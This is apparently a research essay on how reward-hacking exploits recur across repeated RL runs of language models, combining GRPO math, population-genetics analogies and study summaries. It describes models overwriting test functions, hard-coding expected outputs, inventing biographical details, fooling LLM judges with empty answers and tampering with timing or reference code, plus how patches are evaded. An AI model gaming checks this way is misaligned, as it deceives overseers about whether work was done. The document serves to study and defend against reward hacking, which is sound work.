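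The ten runs become more like a single population when developers combine their results. They might keep only the best-scoring run, merge several models by averaging their weights, or train a new model on the models' outputs (distillation). Exploits with separate origins can then enter the same descendant, and the comparison to a soft sweep fits.

Selection between runs can also make a rare exploit much more likely to survive. Suppose each of ten runs has a 5% chance of ending up with an exploit, and exploiting always earns a higher score than honest work. If the developers keep the run with the highest score, they have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of keeping a model that exploits.

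### Shared ancestry

Ralph and Coop assume that no copies of the useful mutation exist at the start. Runs from one starting model may break this assumption, because they all inherit that model's tendency, if any, to use the exploit. Lee and Coop, in *Distinguishing among modes of convergent adaptation using population genomic data*, distinguish three ways separate populations can come to share an adaptation: the mutation arises in each of them, they inherit it from a common ancestor, or migrants carry it between them. Their results suggest that two populations of monkeyflowers tolerate copper because of an allele that was present before copper mining began. In killifish that tolerate industrial pollution, they found both independent mutations and gene flow at a single place in the genome.

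Developers need to fix the reward when runs discover an exploit independently, and to correct the starting model when runs inherit the tendency from it. If they copy outputs from one run into the training data of another, they also have to check what they copy. *Convergent Evolution During Local Adaptation to Patchy Landscapes* models two separate habitats in which mutation and migration are competing routes to adaptation, and the second habitat adapts through whichever allele establishes itself first. Similarly, a new run trained on thousands of exploiting answers would probably learn the exploit from them long before discovering it independently.

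Populations can also share an allele even though selection made it common separately in each. Lee and Coop (2019), in *Population genomics perspectives on convergent adaptation*, measure how much of selection's work was done before two populations split. If selection raised the allele's frequency from x₁ to x₂ in the common ancestor, and then from x₂ to 100% in each descendant, the shared part is:

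ln(x₂/x₁) / [ln(x₂/x₁) + 2 ln(1/x₂)]

On this scale, each tenfold increase counts equally. Suppose earlier training raised an exploit's frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand, and two runs from that model each raised it to nearly 100%. By analogy, a third of the work was shared. If the earlier training had raised the frequency to one in ten, the shared fraction would be 71%. With ten runs, the 2 in the formula becomes 10, and the fractions fall to 9% and 33%.

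Ten runs with the same exploit are strong evidence that the reward favours it, but only if the exploit was rare in the starting model. If it was already common there, the evidence is weaker, because the runs may all have inherited the exploit from that model.

### How often separate runs find the same exploit

In genetics, Θ measures how often a mutation arises in a population. The closest counterpart for a run is the number of exploits it can expect to sample, which is the starting rate multiplied by the number of rollouts. Suppose that a model exploits the run_tests() loophole in 0.09% of rollouts before training, a realistic rate for a small model, and that each step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The expected number of exploits per step is:

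256 × 0.0009 = 0.23

The chance that a run samples at least one exploit within 20 steps, or 5,120 rollouts, is:

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^5,120 ≈ 99%

If ten runs each have an independent 99% chance of sampling the exploit, the chance that all ten do is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. By the time engineers notice the exploit in one run, each of the others has almost certainly sampled it too.

A much rarer exploit gives a very different result. At a rate of one in a million, a run of 200 steps, or 51,200 rollouts, has only a 5% chance of sampling it even once:

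| Starting rate | Expected exploits per run | Chance that a given run samples one | Chance that at least one of ten runs does | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 40% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 0.09% | 46 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The Ewens formula describes origins that share one population, so it isn't needed for separate runs, which don't compete. Which of the first two rows applies makes a large difference to the developers. At one in a million, if any of the ten runs samples the exploit, there is a 79% chance that only one does. At one in 100,000, about four of the ten runs sample it on average.

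Developers usually don't know the starting rate of an exploit they have never seen, so finding it in one run should make them expect it in others. Suppose they consider rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 equally likely. Before looking at any run, they should estimate a 52% chance that a given run has sampled the exploit. Once they find it in one run, the higher rate becomes about twenty times as likely as the lower one, and their estimate for each of the other runs should rise to 95%.

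These figures assume that the rate stays constant and that rollouts are independent. Training changes the rate, since a model that gets better at coding may exploit less, or may write more test functions of every kind. Rollouts on the same prompt also tend to resemble each other. Suppose the average rate is still 0.09%, but the model exploits 9% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. The chance that a run samples an exploit within 20 steps would then fall from 99% to 92%, and the chance that all ten do would fall from 90% to 43%.

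A model can also sample an exploit without learning it. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. More rollouts per prompt could bring onset forward, as the calculation suggests, but onset also depends on what happens after the exploit appears.

### How GRPO treats a rare exploit

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out its advantages for the case in which every answer either passes or fails. If a fraction p of the rollouts pass, they are:

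each pass: √((1 − p)/p)

each failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

For the earlier example of one pass in 16, the formulas give √15, or about 3.9, for the pass and −0.26 for each failure. *SPPO* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which would give 3.75 and −0.25. The extra 0.5 that Deng and colleagues award for code that compiles makes no difference if all the answers compile, because subtracting the mean removes it.

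The advantage of a lone exploit depends on how the other 15 rollouts do:

| Honest passes among the other 15 | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0 | No failures |

Training therefore reinforces a rare exploit most strongly on prompts where honest attempts fail. This may explain why Deng and colleagues saw reward hacking begin relatively early when they put easy problems first. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems later in training, where correct answers are too rare to compete with exploits.

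A large advantage for one rollout does not mean a large update overall, because the other rollouts matter too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G rollouts pass, the update for that prompt is:

√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures)

The "direction" of a rollout is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. When one of 16 rollouts passes, the multiplier is 0.24, about half its maximum of 0.5, which it reaches when eight pass. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which squares the multiplier. If an exploit is the only rollout that passes, the multiplier is then 23% of its maximum instead of 48%, so an exploit that starts out rare should spread more slowly.

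Rare behaviours spread slowly even in ordinary GRPO. In a population under constant selection, a mutation that starts at 0.09% takes about 1.5 times as long to reach half the population as one that starts at 1%, and a mutation that starts at one in a million takes 3 times as long. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, with a checker that passes one kind of answer and rejects the rest, the corresponding figures are 3.4 times and about 100 times. Small groups slow the start further, because most of them contain no example of the rare behaviour. Learning that carries over between prompts should speed up the start, but these equations omit it because they treat each prompt separately.

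Rad and colleagues developed their model to study checkers that make mistakes. They define J as the chance that the checker passes a right answer minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. Wrong answers eventually disappear if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. When they trained a language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

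A model can learn to repeat an exploit, unlike a random mistake. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and the one wrong answer in a thousand that overwrites the tests. J starts at 0.999. But overwriting earns the reward every time, so it can become a larger share of the wrong answers. If it comes to account for all of them, J is zero, and the checker no longer distinguishes right from wrong. A low error rate measured before training therefore gives little protection against an exploit.

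### After a mechanism patch

Now suppose the developers patch the scoring program so that it runs only the real tests. Suppose also that in one run still in progress, the model already overwrites the tests in 95% of its rollouts, and that none of those rollouts solves the problem. The exploit no longer earns any reward, but whether the model unlearns it depends on the other 5% of rollouts.

When every rollout in a group fails with the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't make the exploit less likely. If one honest attempt passes, its advantage is 3.9, and each failed attempt, whether honest or an exploit, has an advantage of about −0.26. Training then reinforces honest solutions the same way it reinforced the exploit, provided the run samples some.

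If a share r of rollouts pass, the chance that all 16 in a group fail is (1 − r)¹⁶. If one in five of the remaining honest attempts succeeds, r is 1%, and about 85% of groups fail entirely and provide no signal. If only one in 50 succeeds, r is 0.1% and about 98% of groups provide no signal. Under the equations of Rad and colleagues, honest solutions take about 3.2 times as long to grow from 0.1% to half of all rollouts as they do from 1%. Runs that have exploited the loophole for longest, and prompts that are hardest to solve honestly, should therefore recover last. Easy prompts could speed up recovery if what the model relearns on them carries over to hard ones.

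DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more groups to replace them. A larger share of each update would then come from groups in which an honest attempt had passed, so the exploit should decline in fewer steps, although each step would need more rollouts.

Even when every advantage is zero, the model may still change. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model. If the reference is the starting model, where the exploit was rare, this penalty pushes the model back towards honest attempts. In Mroueh's solution for the ideal result of each round of training, an answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on whether the answer passes. A failed exploit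 and a failed honest attempt have the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities would return to its value in the reference model.

Real training runs for a limited number of steps and may approach that result slowly, especially if the penalty is weak. If the developers have updated the reference to a checkpoint that already exploits the loophole, the penalty would preserve the exploit instead.

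Small details of the reward can also undermine a patch. Suppose compiling earns 0.5 points, and 15 rollouts contain failed exploits that compile, while one honest attempt does not compile. Each failed exploit then has an advantage of +0.26, and the honest attempt has an advantage of −3.87. This update would make the exploit more likely even though the patch has closed the loophole.

A model may also have learned to add a rigged test to every answer, even correct ones. If four of 16 such answers pass the real tests, those four have an advantage of 1.73 each and the other 12 have −0.58 each. These advantages sum to zero, so training reinforces the better solutions without making the rigged test less likely. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a variant with no benefit of its own spreads because it sits beside a useful one. The rigged test becomes less common only if answers that include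 it pass less often than answers without it.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by giving detected exploits a lower reward than honest failures. In a group of 15 exploits and one honest failure, the honest failure would then have an advantage of 3.9, even though no attempt solved the problem. But this requires a program that recognises exploits, and the program would not penalise a variant it missed.

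### Predictions for each fix

Fixing the model in one run should leave the exploit in the other runs unchanged. The exploit still earns reward, so whether the fix works in the repaired run depends on how rare it makes the exploit. If the developers return to a checkpoint with a rate of 0.09%, the run has a 99% chance of sampling the exploit again within 20 steps. If further training reduces the rate to one in a million, the chance is 5% over 200 steps. If developers correct the shared starting model, the same calculation applies to every later run.

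The effect of a surface patch depends on the variants it misses. Suppose the starting model overwrites the tests with an empty function in 0.08% of rollouts and with a few easy checks in 0.01%. A filter for empty functions would increase the average wait for the first rewarded exploit from about 4 steps to 39. But a new run would still have a 99% chance of sampling the easy checks at least once in 200 steps.

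In a run that has already learned to use the empty function, the missed variant may be more common than it was in the starting model. If it makes up 1% of rollouts, about 15% of groups contain it, and it gets the full advantage of 3.9 when all other attempts in the group fail. It could therefore replace the blocked variant faster than it would spread in a new run. However, if one variant displaces the others during training, a run patched late may rarely produce the missed variant.

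A mechanism patch should work best in runs that have not yet reached onset, because the exploit stops earning reward while it is still rare and the repaired reward does not make it spread. In runs past onset, recovery should depend on how often honest attempts still succeed and on the strength of the KL penalty. Patching the exploit and also returning to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids most of the need for recovery because the run resumes from a point before the exploit became common.

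Fixing a reward doesn't change a model that has already been trained, which matters most when developers reuse one. If they distil an exploiting model into a new one, the exploit may be common in the new model from the start, whether or not the scoring program has been fixed. The new model would then be in the same position as a run patched after onset if it were trained further with the repaired reward, but the repair would not affect it if it received no more reinforcement learning.

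## Experiments that repeat the same training run

A fix prompted by one run is useful in other runs only if their models have learned the same exploit or are likely to learn it. Researchers can train one model many times with different seeds and measure how often the same exploit appears. Most of the evidence concerns the run_tests() loophole, in which a model earns full reward by supplying its own test function.

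### How many runs learn the exploit

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 LeetCode problems with this loophole, using three seeds. Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps, it did so in about 93% of its answers to new problems. In 79% of all answers to these problems, the code failed the real tests and passed only the model's own, and in another 14%, the code was correct but the model supplied a test function anyway. The new problems used other names for the test function, such as verify_answer(), so the models had learned more than to write one name.

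The team counted a run as exploiting once exploits outnumbered correct answers in a training step. Every run without a countermeasure reached that point, after about 80 to 100 steps. A run with a starting exploit rate of 0.09% should sample the exploit after about four steps on average, so it probably spent most of those 80 to 100 steps reinforcing the exploit rather than finding it.

Three runs can't show that the exploit is inevitable. Even if 30% of runs never learned it, all three would learn it about a third of the time. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the experiment for 400 steps with ten seeds, each of which also changed the order of the problems. All ten runs learned the exploit on the original problems, about 20% of which the model could solve before training. On an easier set, about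 49% of which it could solve before training, only six of ten runs learned the exploit, and exploits took over about 70 steps later on average.

Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy runs to 800 steps to check whether the other four had just been slow to adopt the exploit. The exploit rates barely changed, so whether a run would exploit the loophole seems to have been settled by step 400, even though all ten started from the same model and had the same loophole available throughout.

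Easier problems probably protect a run because honest answers succeed more often, which reduces the advantage of an exploit. But each setting had only ten runs, and if difficulty made no difference, all four runs that escaped would fall in the easy group about 4% of the time. The delay is stronger evidence because a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, according to Wong and colleagues.

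Other kinds of exploit can recur even more uniformly. In another of the team's experiments, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies, and the reward gave detail twice as much weight as accuracy. The model learned to pad its answers with invented dates, institutions and awards. Across ten seeds, the average score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%. The standard errors of about 0.01 imply that single runs typically differed from these averages by about 0.03. Inventing details may recur so reliably because a small model already does it often, so the exploit doesn't depend on a rare event.

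### When the exploit takes over

Deng and colleagues collected a much larger set of 325 repeated runs, covering 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. A recipe is a starting model, a set of problems in a certain order, and the training settings. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and the scoring program accepted any answer that passed them, so a model could pass by writing the expected outputs into its code.

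If a run never reaches onset, the point at which half of its rollouts exploit the loophole, they record its last step instead. To find out how much onset varies, they took the ten runs of each main recipe, split them at random into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. They repeated this 100 times for each recipe. On average, the two medians differed by 23.5%:

| Recipe | Average difference between two five-run medians |
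|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% |
| Random order of problems, first version | 17% |
| Random order of problems, second version | 28% |
| Most exploited problems first | 27% |
| Most exploited problems last | 45% |
| Easiest problems first | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 22% |

The runs with a lower learning rate could show a zero because most of them never reached onset, in which case they would all have the last step as their recorded value. They probably did not all reach onset at the same step. The other seven recipes average 27%.

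Each difference in the table compares two noisy estimates, so the median of a single group of five runs differs from the true median by somewhat less than the difference shown. Individual runs vary more than these medians do. If onsets follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, a 27% difference between two five-run medians implies that about two thirds of runs reach onset between 65% and 154% of the median step. For a recipe with a median onset at step 100, that range is steps 65 to 154, and the first of ten runs would typically reach onset around step 50 and the last around step 190.

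If the engineers with ten runs start them all together and repair the scoring program as soon as the first run reaches onset, the typical run is still about 50 steps from its own onset. A mechanism patch at that point would stop rewarding the exploit before it dominated most of the other runs. If they notice the exploit only after the first run has finished, most of the others may already have learned it.

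One might expect the starting rate of an exploit to determine its onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this by asking a model with about a billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarding it for including a particular word. Each word had its own run:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
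|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100. Prime Intellect concluded that a model can learn any exploit it has some chance of producing, however rare.

The starting rate predicts onset well here because nearly everything else stayed the same. In other runs, the model had to follow writing rules, such as using no commas, and received the hidden reward for using the word "silver". Changing only how the program scored the rules moved the point at which half the answers contained "silver" from step 38 to step 77. The word spread fastest when the model earned credit for the rules only by satisfying all of them, which it almost never did. Prime Intellect doesn't report how much results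 varied between seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues found an effect of similar size when they changed the order of the problems. They designed several new orders and used their simulator to choose the four that it predicted would delay onset. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average under those four than under four simpler orders. The starting model and the set of problems were the same, so the starting rate of the exploit was the same.

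The simulator starts from each problem's probabilities of a correct, exploiting or other answer, which the team estimated by sampling the untrained model 1,024 times on it. At each simulated step, the program takes the next problems in the recipe and draws answers to them at random, using the current probabilities. It then works out how much GRPO would reward each answer compared with the others, and updates every problem:

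new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem, and β adds tendencies that can come from other problems. Both depend on the answers just drawn. If the model overwrites the tests on one problem and earns a high reward, β can make it more likely to overwrite them on a problem where it has never done so. (The full version applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.)

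The team fitted the rules for α and β to the ten small-model runs, then simulated each recipe for the 4B model 100 times. Simulations of the same recipe start with the same probabilities and use the same problems in the same order, differing only in which answers they draw. Their onsets still vary widely, much like those of the real runs, so a few lucky or unlucky draws early in training can shift onset considerably.

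The simulator predicted median onset with an average error of about 11%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. It also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. Five runs of a recipe are therefore a poor guide to when the next five will start exploiting the loophole. If the exploit takes over at step 90 in one run, another run that passes step 90 without it is not necessarily safe.

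### Variants of one exploit

The models overwrote the tests in several ways. *Steering RL Training* lists six:

- leaving the test function empty, with just "return" or "pass"
- writing in the answers to a few tests and checking only those
- writing wrong tests that match the model's own wrong solution
- printing the results instead of checking them
- defining a checking function that never raises an error
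- testing only the simple examples in the problem statement

The list pools all the runs, so it does not show whether each run converged on one variant or produced a mix. That difference would affect how well a filter based on one run worked in the others. A rule that rejected every answer containing a test function would apply to every variant, but it would also reject correct solutions that included a harmless test function.

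Wong and colleagues also trained a detector on answers from three runs that used the exploit, then applied it during new training runs. It suppressed the exploit in repeats of those three runs and in runs with seven other seeds, though less reliably with the new seeds.

The second loophole studied by Deng and colleagues is a counterexample to the equations of Rad and colleagues, which predict that when several variants earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start displaces the rest. Among the untrained model's answers that passed only the visible examples, most were genuine but mistaken attempts, and very few hard-coded the expected outputs. Both kinds earned full reward, yet the hard-coded answers came to dominate training.

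A likely reason is that the equations treat each problem separately. A mistaken method that happens to pass one problem's examples seldom works on the next, but copying the expected outputs into the code works wherever the prompt shows them. In one answer to a problem about colouring a grid, the model's code returned the right numbers for three grid sizes, including 580986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for everything else. This problem ranked first when Deng and colleagues calculated which problems did most to spread exploits to others.

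Separate runs may therefore still converge on one variant, but it may not be the one the starting model produces most often. The variant that works on the most problems may be a better guess.

### Which loophole a run finds

All of these runs start from the same model, or from one of two sizes of it, and face a loophole that the researchers planted. Different teams' setups also overlap. Deng and colleagues used the same wording for the run_tests() prompt, the same number of problems, and many of the same training settings as Wong and colleagues. When ten runs all overwrite the tests, we learn that this exploit recurs under these conditions, but little about which exploit a run would find if the reward had many flaws.

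Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained software players to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. They ran the same training 20 times, starting the player's neural network from new random weights each time instead of from a shared model. In nine runs, the player ended up using a snap shot from the left of the goal, and in the other eleven it used a backhand shot from the right.

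Although the runs inherited nothing from each other, they converged on the same two strategies, presumably because those earned the most reward. Testers who looked at one run and fixed only the shot it used would have missed the shot used by about half of the others. Fuchs and colleagues next trained players one after another and gave no reward for a shot of the same type within two metres of one that an earlier player had used. They trained two series of ten players, and each series found the original two strategies and eight more. When the team first used the method, six of the strategies it found matched exploits that human testers had already discovered.

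A hockey-playing agent that starts from random weights is very different from a language model, and not every good shot is an exploit. The result still shows that 20 repeated runs can agree closely and miss most of a system's weaknesses. The other weaknesses appeared only when the first ones no longer produced reward, and repairing an exploit would have the same effect.

A language model may not find any of the available loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 types of exploit spread across about 750 coding problems. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A trick that works on one of these problems often fails on the next, so training reinforces it less often than under the run_tests() loophole, where the same trick earns full reward on every problem.

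Models also differ in how readily they generalize from some exploits to others. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models are slow to generalize a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. We therefore can't infer how often exploits recur in other models or with other rewards from the frequent recurrence of one planted exploit in Qwen3-4B.

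Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tried to predict which of several loopholes a language model would use first. They trained a small model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer with no content, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The team studied 14 patterns of this kind and calculated each one's exposure:

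exposure = rollouts per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

An exploit's exposure is the number of times a run samples it per step multiplied by the chance that it earns a reward. If 2% of a step's 256 rollouts contain the exploit and the judge accepts half of those, its exposure is about 2.6 rewarded answers per step.

The original model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A run can end before a rare exploit spreads, even if Prime Intellect is right that no exploit is too rare to spread eventually. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They varied the amounts so that the most common pattern was not always the one the judge accepted most often.

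Of the 33 runs that followed, 12 developed an exploit, which the team defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of test answers that fooled the judge with one pattern. In all 12, the first pattern to rise by that much had the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. Problem difficulty mattered, as it did for the run_tests() loophole. Every run that developed an exploit used hard problems, and none of the 12 runs on easy problems developed one.

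The team then planted two patterns in each of three new settings and trained twice in each. Both runs in every pair exploited the same pattern first, as exposure predicted. But runs that start with the same exploit can end with different ones. In one pair, the judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90%. One run had switched to the second pattern by step 300, while the other kept using the first because the second had disappeared from its answers before it could spread. Engineers who looked only at the end of one run would have patched a pattern the other run wasn't using.

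Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of their earlier runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. This is a surface patch, because the rule rejects one form of empty answer but leaves the judge as easy to fool with the others. Another pattern took hold in all four runs, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which pattern it would be. The rule was in place from the first step, so these runs resemble ones that developers start after a repair, not ones that have already learned the blocked exploit. The team had also planted 14 patterns in the model by fine-tuning it beforehand, so a replacement was available. Without that fine-tuning, the model might not have found one within 300 steps.

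## Experiments that attack, repair and attack again

When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of empty answer, their model learned to give another. The same could happen with real test code if it allows several exploits and a repair closes only one. Researchers have examined this by attacking scoring programs, repairing them and attacking them again. Most of these experiments prompt a model to cheat without training it, so they show which exploits are available but not which ones training would reinforce. The exception is SocioHack, which trains a model while the list of repairs grows.

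### Several exploits in one task

Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which a model works through a computer's command line. They prompted three leading models to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and did not show them the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Another language model judged whether each pass was an exploit or a legitimate solution. The researchers checked 49 of the hackable tasks by hand and found none that had been wrongly flagged.

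The true share may be somewhat higher. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) assigns the audit's 3,632 successful exploits to 331 tasks, but a later paper from the same group assigns them to 409. Some tasks appear in two benchmarks, so only 1,860 are distinct. If 409 of those are hackable, the share is 22%.

Many of these tasks have more than one exploit, and the virtual-display task has three. If three training runs each learned a different one, a patch based on the first run would leave the other two runs earning reward as before.

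Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits into overlapping classes. In 62% of them, the model's program passed the tests without implementing real logic. In 29%, the model fabricated the expected output, and in 12%, it replaced or altered system software. The researchers consider these exploits hard to patch because they depend on the individual task and not on test machinery that many tasks share. Developers might be able to protect system software on every task at once, but they have to strengthen weak tests one task at a time.

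### Attack, patch, validate

Zhong and colleagues built a hacker-fixer loop in which language models play three roles. They prompted these models and trained none of them. Each round has three steps:

1. An attacker gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer studies the exploit and changes the tests or their environment to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop removes the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

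The loop stops when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds.

The attacker can read the test code, although a model in training normally can't. This helps it find exploits it would otherwise miss. One task measured how much faster the model's program ran than a reference program. On two occasions, attackers that could read the code found a way to slow down the reference program, but none did in 49 attempts without the code.

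The honest solver matters because a patch can block honest solutions as well as exploits. On the KernelBench benchmark, Zhong and colleagues saved time by replacing the solver with one prewritten solution. That solution did not use the standard method of submitting custom code, so the loop kept patches that blocked that method. The final tests rejected every exploit in the evaluation, but also every honest solution. A model trained on them would have received no reward and learned nothing. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the patches, which raised the honest pass rate above 90% without letting any of those exploits succeed again.

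### One repair for many tasks

KernelBench tasks require a model to write fast code for graphics processors. The 100 tasks that Zhong and colleagues used share one program for checking and timing answers, so an exploit that falsifies the timing works on all of them. To avoid making the same repair 100 times, the fixers put general repairs in a shared pool, which the loops for other tasks copied. By the end, the tests for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own loop.

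To measure the effect, the researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports and prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the ones in the loop, to use them on the first task. Before the repairs, 62% of its 133 attempts succeeded, and with the final tests, none did.

After five rounds, only 5% of the attempts succeeded, but relaxing the overly strict patches raised this to 41%, so most of the protection then came from rules that also blocked honest work. By the eighth round, the tests stopped every attempt even with those rules relaxed.

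The pool helped most when the attacker in the loop could not read the test code. In that setting, known exploits still succeeded 52% of the time after the repairs without the pool, compared with 6% with it. When the attacker could read the code, the loop reduced the rate to 2% even without the pool. An attacker working on one task may miss an exploit that another attacker finds on a different task, and the pool brings the repair to both tasks.

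Terminal Bench is a more varied set of command-line tasks, most of which have their own tests. The same method achieved much less there, as a comparison before and after the repairs shows:

| | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | One program for all tasks | Mostly separate for each task |
| Success with a known exploit | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Success without a hint | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
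| Honest solutions accepted | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench column describes the relaxed tests on the first task, and the Terminal Bench column covers 77 tasks.

Shared test code probably explains part of this difference, but the known exploits also differed. All eight on Terminal Bench came from human researchers and worked by tampering with software that the tests relied on, which was possible because the tests ran in the same environment as the model. The exploits therefore had a common cause even though the tests shared little code. The fixers made the exploits less reliable but did not remove that cause, and the most effective exploit still succeeded in 73% of attempts, down from 87%.

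In a version of the loop where the attacker could not read the Terminal Bench tests, the pooled repairs raised the success rate of known exploits from 43% to 51%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs added new scripts without protecting the underlying software, which gave the exploits more to tamper with.

Some tasks cannot be fixed by patching their tests. One asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so developers would have to redesign the environment to tell the two apart.

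### Moving the tests out of reach

In a follow-up from October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, addressed the common cause directly. They moved the tests to a separate environment, which receives only the files that the task asks the model to produce. The model can then no longer alter the software that runs the tests. They next ran an improved version of the loop for up to 15 rounds, again by prompting models and not training them. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, they measured how often Claude Opus 5 could still cheat:

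| Stage | With known exploits | Without hints | With access to the test code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 95% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Tests moved | 18% | 30% | 96% | 94% |
| After 2 rounds | 10% | 18% | 77% | 93% |
| After 5 rounds | 7% | 13% | 73% | 92% |
| After 15 rounds | 5% | 12% | 63% | 91% |

Moving the tests out of the model's reach reduced the success rate of known exploits from 95% to 18% before the loop had found any exploits. When Zeng and colleagues skipped this step, the full loop reduced the rate only to 82%. This is strong evidence for mechanism patches, because one structural change applied to every task worked far better against these exploits than a long series of repairs without it.

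It did little against an attacker that could read the test code, because running weak tests in a separate environment doesn't make them stronger. After 15 rounds, this attacker still succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 72% of the tasks.

Repeated repair still worked better than a single repair made after collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task. After the single repair, Opus 5 with access to the test code cheated successfully in 83% of attempts, compared with 63% after repeated repair. Repeated repair cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from the extra effort.

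Another likely reason is that some exploits emerge only after others stop working. On one KernelBench task, the attacker first tampered with saved reference answers, then read them, and then altered the reference program. After repairs protected the reference material, it returned fake results during the timed part of the test. When the tests began checking those results too, it reused one correct result instead of computing it again. Three attacks in a row failed only after the fifth repair. Engineers who patched only the first exploit would have seen it disappear while four others were still available.

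The KernelBench results also suggest that exploits may have remained after the earlier fall to 0%. On 53 of its tasks, Opus 5 never succeeded against the final tests when it could not read their code. When it could, it succeeded in 81% of attempts, and at least once on 47 of those tasks. A model in training usually cannot read the test code, but it makes thousands of attempts and learns from the score of each, whereas the attackers in Zhong and colleagues' evaluation received no scores. A model in training is therefore probably more likely to find the remaining exploits than the attackers that could not read the code, but less likely than a model that can.

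### Training against a growing list of rules

Liu and colleagues trained models on SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulations. Of these, 32 come from real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed those amendments and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to score well under the original rules.

At each training step, the model reads the rules and writes several plans, and a second language model simulates what each plan would achieve. A plan gets no reward if it breaks a rule that the researchers added after an earlier exploit.

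The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that authorities had closed. Liu and colleagues trained four other models in the same way, and these rediscovered between 46% and 52%. We can't tell from these figures how many loopholes the models had in common. Two models that find 61% and 52% must share at least 13% of the full list, and would share about 32% if their discoveries were independent. A rule made in response to one model would often be relevant to another, but not always.

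The model could already find many of the loopholes before training. When the researchers drew the same number of plans from the untrained model and added no rules, the plans covered 54% of the historical loopholes. Several runs from the same starting model could therefore find the same exploits. When the untrained model had to comply with a growing list of rules, it found only 43%. The trained model, also under a growing list, found 61%, so training seems to have helped it find loopholes that the new rules left open.

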